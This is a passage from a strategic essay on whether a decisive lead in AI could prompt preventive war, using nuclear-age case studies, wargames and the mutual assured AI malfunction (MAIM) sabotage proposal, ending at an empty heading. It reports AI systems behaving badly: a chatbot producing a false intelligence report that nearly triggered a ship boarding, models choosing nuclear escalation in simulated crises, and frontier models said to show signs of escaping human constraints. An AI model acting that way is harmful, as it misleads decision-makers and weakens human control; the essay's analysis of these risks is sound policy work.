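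Scarcity affected both countries. American defence spending fell from $83 billion in 1945 to $13 billion in 1949 as voters and Congress demanded demobilisation. The Soviet Union built its bomb while recovering from a devastating invasion. Krepinevich uses this case to show that a poorer state can keep up in a military revolution, though he doubts that it can do so indefinitely against a rich and determined rival. He also calls nuclear weapons comparatively cheap, while Horowitz stresses their enormous cost. These claims are compatible because the wartime American project cost about $2 billion, which was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, but few other countries could have found that sum in the 1940s.

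Some Americans did argue for preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), finds that the idea had more support inside the government than historians had assumed, especially after the Soviet test, when officials could see the American advantage shrinking. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed that the United States start a war to compel peace. Days later, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, commandant of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites within a week. President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September, and NSC-68, that year's main strategy paper, also advised against it. The government rearmed instead, and defence spending almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953.

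Moral objections and the prospect of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe both mattered in these debates, and historians can't cleanly separate their influence. For the intermediate scenario, fear of such an attack is safer to rely on than moral objections, because it would also restrain a less scrupulous government.

### China's nuclear programme in the 1960s

The next decade is a harder test, because the United States was far stronger than China and had expected a Chinese bomb for years. In 1964, it had about 29,000 nuclear warheads and China had none. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), use American archives to show how seriously officials considered an attack. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American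 action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the military risks and political costs of an attack. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack based on their understanding of the programme might have missed important parts of it.

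The Soviet Union considered the same question five years later, after its troops fought Chinese forces on the border in March 1969. At a lunch in Washington that August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive. China then had perhaps 50 warheads and few reliable ways to deliver them. Historians still debate whether the Soviets were planning an attack or trying to frighten China into talks. Talks began in October, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

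A leader can therefore have an overwhelming advantage, years of warning and no fear of defeat, and still decide that an attack isn't worth it. But the United States also had little to gain from attacking, because American officials expected China's bomb to make little difference. Green or Purple, by contrast, might expect the other's AI to decide everything. China was also poorer, which limited how quickly it could turn one successful test into a force that threatened either superpower.

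### Precision weapons from Ogarkov to the Gulf War

Soviet officers understood the next military revolution before most Americans did. In the mid to late 1970s, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment noticed that the Soviet military believed a period of major change in warfare had begun. The office recalls this in the foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), a Pentagon assessment first issued in 1992. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, warned that accurate conventional weapons were approaching the effectiveness of nuclear ones.

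The American journalist Leslie Gelb later described a 1983 conversation in which Ogarkov told him that American children played with computers while many offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. Ogarkov thought the Soviet Union couldn't catch up without an economic revolution, and doubted that it could have one without a political revolution. By CIA estimates, the Soviet Union was already spending around 15% of its output on defence, more than twice the American share. No Soviet leader started a war to avoid falling further behind. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, which protected it even as its tanks became more vulnerable.

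The lead became obvious to everyone in the Gulf War of 1991, but the technology was not new. Krepinevich points out that American aircraft dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War. Even in 1991, only about 8% of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used were precision-guided. He compares the war to the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke through the German lines within hours. This surprised the British commanders, who had no plan for exploiting it. In his view, both Cambrai and the Gulf War showed a revolution in its early stages.

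The American lead in precision weapons lasted for at least two decades, far longer than the nuclear monopoly. It didn't cause the Gulf War, which began with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but it surely made later wars against weak states look easier. American leaders expected a quick victory when they invaded Iraq in 2003. A long Green lead might have a similar effect, leaving smaller countries more exposed while nuclear weapons protect Purple.

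### Attacks on weapons programmes

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and didn't retaliate directly. It is less clear whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret, better-funded weapons programme. That programme ended only after the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 turned out better for Israel, because Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor.

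Iran had a much larger programme than either. Israel and the United States bombed it for 12 days in June 2025, and destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

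The attackers' own estimates of the damage conflicted. An Israeli military spokesman said the campaign had delayed the programme by several years, RTÉ reported. Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* describes a leaked American intelligence assessment that suggested a delay of months, which the CIA's director disputed, citing newer intelligence.

Iran's enriched uranium matters more than the buildings. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. The IAEA's director said this could make as many as ten bombs. At about 44 kilograms per bomb, Iran would still have had enough for one even if the attackers had destroyed nine-tenths of the stock. They seem to have destroyed much less. The Arms Control Association's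 *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* judged the stock likely to be intact, though out of reach because of the bombing.

The first campaign didn't settle the matter. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that American and Iranian negotiators met in Oman on 6 February 2026. But the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking command centres, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Israel also hit a site that may have been meant for testing explosives for nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, and the war used up American interceptors that will take years to replace.

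In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that was supposed to end the war. It called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). By early November, the two governments were still far from a final deal, Hafezi and Choukeir reported in *Iran, US still far apart on deal* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes a further IAEA report that month, which noted regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its uranium.

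The attacks also left the attackers less certain about what remains of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran hasn't let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and it told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed under threat of attack. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that its own knowledge is incomplete. But an American threat assessment from March 2026 contained no indication that Iran had resumed enrichment or taken steps to build a weapon. The attacks may have delayed the programme, though it took two wars in nine months to do so.

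Iraq, Syria and Iran all lacked nuclear weapons, and none of them could do the attackers unacceptable harm. Iran responded to the American bombing in June 2025 by firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, apparently after giving a warning, and caused no casualties. But some states built their first bomb without being attacked. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its first in October 1964. Until then, their size, strong conventional armies and vulnerable neighbours helped protect them.

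Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, other countries' nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so after earlier violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests diverged. Green and Purple could well meet two or three of these conditions. But both have nuclear weapons, and there is hardly any precedent for attacking the weapons programme of a state that can retaliate with them. The nearest precedent is India's reported attack on Pakistani nuclear-weapons infrastructure in 2025, during a war that had already begun.

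### The cases side by side

| Case | Size of the lead | Rivals' warning | How long it lasted | What scarcity did | Attack because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder artillery, from the 1420s | Guns could break old walls | Almost a century | Several decades | Favoured rich states | Yes, by leaders against weaker neighbours |
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | Ten heavy guns against four | Months for the ship, years for the rivalry | 34 months over Germany | Slowed Germany's building | No, though Fisher proposed one |
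| Russia's growth before 1914 | Expected: nearly half a million more men | About three years | Never tested | Limited Germany's response | Disputed, but it probably made Germany readier for war |
| American bomb, 1945–1949 | Total on paper, 50 bombs by mid-1948 | Before the first test, through spies | Just over four years | Kept the arsenal and budget small | No |
| China's bomb, 1960s | About 29,000 American warheads against none in 1964 | Several years | The monopoly over China ended in 1964, but superiority continued | Slowed China's progress | No, though both superpowers considered it |
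| Precision weapons, 1970s–1991 | Large against armies without them | More than a decade | At least two decades | Kept the Soviet Union from catching up | No, but wars on weak states became easier |
| Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Israel could strike freely | Little warning of the attack | Not a contest between equals | Didn't stop Iraq from starting again | Yes, to prevent a bomb |
| Iran's programme, 2025–2026 | Israel and the United States were far stronger | Years of open threats | Outcome still open | Cost the United States scarce interceptors | Yes, twice |

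The table supports Burdette and Demelash more than it supports the alarmed reading of the model. Between major powers in the nuclear age, leaders talked about preventive attack and then chose something less drastic. But Germany in 1914, the case with the most destructive outcome, is also the one most like Purple's position, with a visible deadline, a rival growing stronger and an unrelated dispute that turned into a crisis. That case predates nuclear weapons, and the argument for optimism depends mostly on this difference.

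### How far the comparison can be trusted

Four of these cases involve major powers in the nuclear age, if the American and Soviet debates about China count separately. If the chance of an attack had been 40% each time, all four would still have ended peacefully about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Four peaceful outcomes are therefore enough to rule out near-certain war, but not to show that the risk was low.

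These cases are also famous, and famous cases aren't a fair sample. Adding Japan in 1941 would make the record look worse. Krepinevich notes that Japan built a first-rate carrier force with less than 20% of America's output. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, and an American embargo was cutting off most of their oil. Scarcity and the prospect of falling further behind pushed Japan towards attacking Pearl Harbor. Britain's acceptance of American naval growth after 1900 would improve the record, but few people remember it because it didn't lead to war. A fair count would need every large shift in military power, including the uneventful ones, and historians don't agree on which shifts qualify.

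The last limit, which affects every row of the table, is that these technologies did little to improve themselves. Krepinevich reminds American planners that monopolies are transient, and Lawfare similarly describes rivals copying new weapons and tactics until the advantage disappears, but that pattern comes from technologies of this kind. Dreadnought didn't help to design the next battleship, and atomic bombs didn't make American physicists think faster. Artillery came closest, because taxes from conquered land paid for more guns, but that process took decades.

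AI could shorten the loop to months. America's four-year monopoly gave it four years of extra research. If Green's AI doubled the pace of research each year, starting from the ordinary pace, Green would make 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years of ordinary progress in the same four years. Even if Purple copied everything Green had in the first year, it could end up further behind than when it started. The fielding lag is more likely to carry over from these cases, since Green would still need factories and trained crews, as the United States did with its unassembled bombs.

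## Judging what leaders believe and how a crisis could go wrong

In 1964, American officials left China's nuclear programme alone partly because they expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little. If they had expected it to leave the United States defenceless, they might have ordered an attack. Purple's choice likewise depends on what its leaders think Green's AI can do, and they may be wrong.

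Suppose Green has only a 0.5% chance of destroying all of Purple's nuclear forces, and its leaders have no intention of trying. But Purple's generals think the chance is 90%. In a confrontation over Orange, they might fire first to forestall an attack. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes the general point that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever its real state. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire.

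*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the beliefs that could lead a rival to preventive war. Purple must think that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that Green is on course to get one, and that Green would then trample on Purple's interests. If Purple puts these at 80%, 70% and 50%, the combined chance is 28%, which is about the level at which attacking became the better choice in the earlier model. If the last figure falls to 40%, the combined chance is 22% and Purple should keep the peace, even though its view of the technology hasn't changed.

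The leader can also misjudge. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor believes a new technology will bring a quick and easy victory. Its examples include Germany's railways and war plan in 1914 and American precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. The essay concedes that quick victories sometimes happen, and it doesn't count the leaders who held such a belief and stayed at peace. Still, a Green government that overrated its sensors would fit the pattern well.

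Some false beliefs make war less likely. If Green thinks Purple's decoys are better than they are, it has less reason to attack. But Purple can't rely on Green making that mistake.

### What a rival can and cannot see

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellites helped to correct this belief in a "missile gap". In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better photographs, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Launchers are large and much alike, which makes them easier to count.

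Data centres are large objects too, but counting them reveals much less. Suppose Purple photographs the power lines and cooling equipment at Green's data centres and correctly works out how much electricity they use. It still has to guess what share of the computing goes to building new models, which could be anything from 10% to 60%. If chip efficiency is also uncertain by a factor of 2 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, Purple's estimate of Green's effective research effort spans a factor of 36. This estimate covers only effort, not how capable the resulting models are. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that even an accurate test of a model wouldn't reveal how it would perform in battle.

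The British cyber tests show how little satellites might reveal about an AI's abilities. Purple probably could not have told from satellite images of OpenAI's data centres whether they were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which never beat the hardest network, or GPT-6 Astra, which beat it in every completed run. The results also surprised the network's builders, so Green's own government may not know what its AI can do until someone tries it.

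Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computer systems. Purple's leaders might refuse to back down because they were counting on missiles that Green had disabled. Green couldn't warn them without losing its advantage. This is an extreme case of the private information that can make bargaining fail.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. That should restrain a careful government, but without an agreed threshold, a frightened one could treat almost any breakthrough as the last chance to act. According to AI Frontiers, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model did better than Americans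 expected, commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment".

The same article argues that leaders tolerate inferiority less easily in AI than in older weapons. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many, but the article claims that no leader would accept having 16% of a rival's AI capability. It offers no evidence about actual leaders for this claim, and the comparison is weak because nobody has a unit for measuring AI capability. The lack of a unit may be part of the danger, since Purple can't tell whether it has 16% of its rival's capability or 85%.

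### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks the main risk comes from an extended period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. If so, a government might want to get through that period quickly. A faster and more transparent race could give states a shared understanding of the risks, and AGI itself might then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

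Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed is the danger. He says fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, as is already visible in the commercial sector, and that the consequences get worse as AI systems improve. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

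This dispute depends partly on how much racing raises the yearly risk of war. If miscalculation brings a 2% chance of war in each year of the uncertain period, the risk over ten years is about 18%. Racing that shortens the period to three years lowers the total risk only if the yearly chance stays below about 6.5%. On these figures, Kreps is right unless racing more than roughly triples the yearly risk, in which case Brundage is right.

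The calculation assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. In the intermediate scenario, Purple's worst period may start then, because Green has its designs but not yet its weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar problem in its model. Perfect information calms the early stages of a race, but a state that learns its rival is close to the threshold may rush an unsafe AGI into use to avoid losing everything. The paper proposes combining verification with a way of sharing the prize.

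Several kinds of evidence would help decide between Kreps and Brundage. Kreps's case would be stronger if American and Chinese estimates of each other's AI moved closer together as the systems improved, or if developers and governments published more test results as competition intensified. If they published less, or if accidents and false alarms became much more frequent each year, that would support Brundage. It would also matter whether rivals were fielding countermeasures as fast as new threats appeared.

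The evidence so far is mixed. Britain and the United States have tested a leading Chinese model and published the results, so a fast race can coexist with some openness. But Kreps's argument requires transparency as well as speed, and a government that thinks it is winning a race has an obvious reason to hide its best work. The bargaining model also supports Brundage's argument, because a deal was possible when power shifted gradually but not when it shifted suddenly.

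### What exercises can show

RAND has explored how officials might react to such news. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. The players, led by someone acting as the US national security adviser, were first told by US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company had asked for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it said represented AGI.

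The players had to judge both claims before they could recommend anything to the president, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. They disagreed about what AGI would bring. Players who thought reaching it first would give a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but undermine crisis stability with China. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

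The exercise is good evidence about which beliefs push people towards risky choices, but much weaker evidence about how likely real leaders are to make them. Richard Girven of RAND writes that the wider series has run 52 times with nine scenarios, in two-hour sessions totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, which is about 13 players a session. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and none of them faced real consequences or a real Chinese government. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

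Other researchers have used AI to play one of the sides. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of Americans played the US side in a Taiwan crisis set in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. Each side had a limited number of tokens to allocate across ten kinds of target, such as ports, airports and freight railways, so the game at least included scarcity. The agent can faithfully reproduce Beijing's past behaviour, but all of those operations took place while China's nuclear deterrent was secure, and a Chinese leader who feared losing it might behave quite differently.

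The Heritage Foundation ran an exercise called Azure Dragon, then trained a language model on the results to run more simulations. Results from both the exercise and the simulations suggested that a limited nuclear war could grow out of heavy conventional fighting over Taiwan without automatically becoming an all-out exchange. The simulations only weakly confirm the exercise, because a model trained on what the players did will tend to reproduce their assumptions, however many times it runs.

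Some studies put language models directly in command. In an early one, George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI version of the US National Security Council offered a broad range of well-organised options, including some that the human players would have adopted if they had thought of them. It also ignored specific questions. Today's models are far more capable, so the finding about the quality of its options probably matters more than the finding that it ignored questions.

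A King's College London study that made headlines in February 2026 found that language models in simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers. The article questions whether this tells us much about war, because leaders would neither hand such a decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. That seems right about the final order to launch, but leaders form their judgement over days of briefings, which AI may draft. If the models that summarise the options present escalation as normal, a president who freely chooses to escalate could still be following the models' advice. None of these studies tested whether AI-drafted briefings affect leaders in this way.

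### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

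Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air.

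Officials stopped the operation just before it was due to begin. According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), they looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had produced it with AI, and discovered the chatbot's mistake. So the safeguard that worked was people going back to the underlying evidence. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

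The account rests on four anonymous sources, and "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. The United States has made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993, it accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks, until an agreed inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999, the United States misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and bombed it, killing three people, but no war followed. So a boarding in 2026 probably would not have led to war by itself. It would have been far more dangerous if China had already believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

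Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough, makes such errors more likely to spread. The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose Purple has an AI warning system that detects 99% of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there are none. In a calm year, Purple thinks there is a 0.1% chance that Green is preparing to attack, and an alarm raises this to about 2%. During a dispute over Orange, Purple starts at 1%, and the same alarm raises it to 17%. That is above the 10% at which Purple should strike first in Schelling's unequal example, although five out of six such alarms would be false. If Purple's officers wrongly think the false-alarm rate is 1%, they will put the chance of an attack at 50%.

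A second check helps only if it is independent. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of false reports would together miss 1 in 100. If the second reads only the first reviewer's AI summary, they may still miss 1 in 10.

Independent checks also need analysts who can tell when a chatbot is wrong. These analysts are scarce, and training them takes longer than buying the chatbot. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

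Checking takes time, which leaders may not have in a crisis. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for verifying a missile attack and choosing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes, and says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut it to less than ten. Leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, but had time to reject them.

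Too much suspicion can also be harmful. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, Defense One reported. If Green's president sent Purple a truthful video message that the ships near Orange were turning back, Purple's leaders might now wonder whether it was fake.

### What American and Chinese leaders say and do

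American leaders talk as if the AI race will have a single winner. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report, and insists that the United States leads and will keep leading. His National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future", according to AI Frontiers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND told senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack that left the victim unable to respond in kind.

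It isn't clear what Trump thinks the winner of the AI race gets. His slogan could refer to a contest for markets or for military dominance. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that he has also opposed drastic curbs on AI. This suggests that falling behind worries him more than losing control of the technology.

China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve global leadership in AI. Official Chinese writing has also begun to treat superintelligence as a danger. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This fear of AI itself could make Beijing more interested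 in agreed limits. But a government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously could also easily come to fear that its rival will have one first.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government yet behaves as if it expects to dominate or be dominated within a few years. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is mainly about adoption. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the strategy would give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, even though different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards. In September, Washington was preparing for a state visit by President Xi Jinping, at which the two leaders were expected to discuss AI. Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models, and it would be odd for China to allow this if it thought those models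 would decide its survival.

Leaders can hide what they believe, and they exaggerate to win budgets, so actions that require sacrifice are a better guide than speeches. An analyst should worry if China suddenly stopped its companies from releasing open models, if either government took direct control of its leading AI laboratories, or if either began dispersing its nuclear forces without an ordinary military reason. One such step could have an innocent explanation, but several within a few months would suggest that leaders had started to believe a decisive lead was coming, whether or not they were right.

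## Deciding whether to threaten a rival's AI projects

If Purple's leaders came to believe that Green was heading for a decisive lead, they could threaten to sabotage Green's AI, a step between waiting and going to war. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that such threats could keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

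### How the threat should work

A state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and its rivals couldn't trust it to leave them alone. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that rivals would disable such a project before it succeeded, and that they already could. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why rivals already could. The best AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

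Purple would start by spying on Green's project. If Purple became alarmed, it would turn to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Each step would give Green a warning and time to stop. If Green expected this escalation, it should not bid for dominance in the first place, so Purple should seldom have to go beyond the early steps.

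This is closer to deterrence by denial than to nuclear retaliation, because Purple stops the project instead of punishing Green for an attack. In September 2025, before the second war with Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging now that two campaigns have left the attackers unsure what remains of the programme.

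The proposal includes several measures to keep the threats from escalating. Rivals would discuss which developments they would not tolerate and how they would respond to each. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. In time, they would let each other verify how the data centres were being used.

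Oscar Delaney points out in a paper for IAPS that the proposal combines a forecast with a recommendation. States might sabotage each other's AI whether or not anyone thinks they should, and threatening sabotage could be good policy in principle but fail in practice. To deter Green, Purple must be able to see Green's progress, damage the project more than once, and let Green know roughly what would provoke an attack. Green must also prefer giving way to hitting back hard.

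### Whether Purple could see the danger in time

The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test because its weather aircraft carried paper filters that caught radioactive particles. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that any instrument will detect superintelligence the way those filters detected the test.

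Data centres reveal little about the AI inside them, and Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that there are many projects to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, some at several sites. Spying on them all is hard, and a spy who learns how far Green has got may also learn how to copy its work. Green therefore has a good reason to catch the spies that MAIM depends on.

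Delaney is more optimistic about detection, partly because he expects a takeoff lasting months or years, which would give China time to notice. But even a good warning system could fail if the scheme had to last for years. Suppose Purple reviews Green's progress every three months and has a 3% chance each time of wrongly concluding that Green is about to break out. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. A false alarm would do little harm if Purple responded only with more spying, but it could start a war if Purple launched missile attacks.

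Within days of the proposal's publication, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of premature attacks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since Purple would fear Green even without MAIM. But they also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they come to understand the stakes, and a government that regards sabotage as normal would probably act on weaker evidence.

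### Whether sabotage would make Green stop

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat gives Green much reason to stop. Green would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if Purple destroyed it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

The RAND objection is strong against a threat to the project alone, but much weaker against a threat combined with a deal. Suppose Green values success at 10, the attempt uses resources worth 1, and giving up is worth 0. Green should then continue unless Purple has at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If sabotage would also do Green 5 worth of other harm, through lost commercial computing and a wider conflict, the threshold falls to 60%. If Purple also offered Green something worth 2 for stopping, such as matching limits on its own AI, the threshold would fall to about 47%.

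Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if Green kept going. Green would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking Purple. If Green ignored every warning, Purple would at least know that Green was hostile and could consider "sober next steps". They don't say what these steps would be, but if they include war, the threat would only have postponed the decision about preventive war.

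The effects of even successful sabotage may not last. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. If Green were nine months ahead, a six-month delay would still leave it three months ahead, and Purple would need to succeed again to overtake it. Meanwhile, Green would repair the weakness Purple had exploited.

Green could also spread the work across, say, five sites, so that it could continue from any one that survived. If Purple has an 80% chance of disabling each site, independently of the others, it has only a 33% chance of disabling all five. But a project reduced to one site would be slow, and a delay might be enough for Purple. Delaney adds that the suspicion of tampering could itself hold Green back, because generals may refuse to use a model that Purple might have corrupted.

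Better protection for AI projects could make the situation more dangerous overall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the whole scheme would rest on threats of missile attack. Purple would be left with only the option most likely to start a war.

### Whether a red line is necessary

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, since a state knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks such a line. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also says that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line, as well as a credible commitment to respond. It finds that MAIM in its current form does not fully meet these conditions.

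Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research that runs fully autonomously rather than with AI helping people. Delaney objects that this boundary is blurred and that a state could approach it in small steps. If AI did 80%, then 90%, then 97% of the work on Green's next model, and finished its share almost instantly, research could go up to 5, 10 and 33 times as fast as without AI. The last step adds only seven percentage points but produces the largest acceleration, so Purple can't judge the danger by how much AI's share of the work rises.

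Another problem, according to the critic David Abecassis, is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving Purple no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years, and that rivals who could inspect each other's data centres could agree on earlier red lines.

They also argue that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no state has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of a Russian pilot who doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot him down, but is still more careful than he would be without the threat. Both examples are plausible, but neither shows that vagueness caused the restraint, because Russia has many other reasons not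 to provoke NATO.

Purple could also use the sabotage itself to show where its limits are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, mild attacks would show Green it had crossed a line. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on Green knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters Green whoever is behind it. But an attack can't show Green where Purple's limits are if Green doesn't know that Purple carried it out. Green might think a failed training run was an accident and miss the warning, or it might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

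### Whether Green would back down

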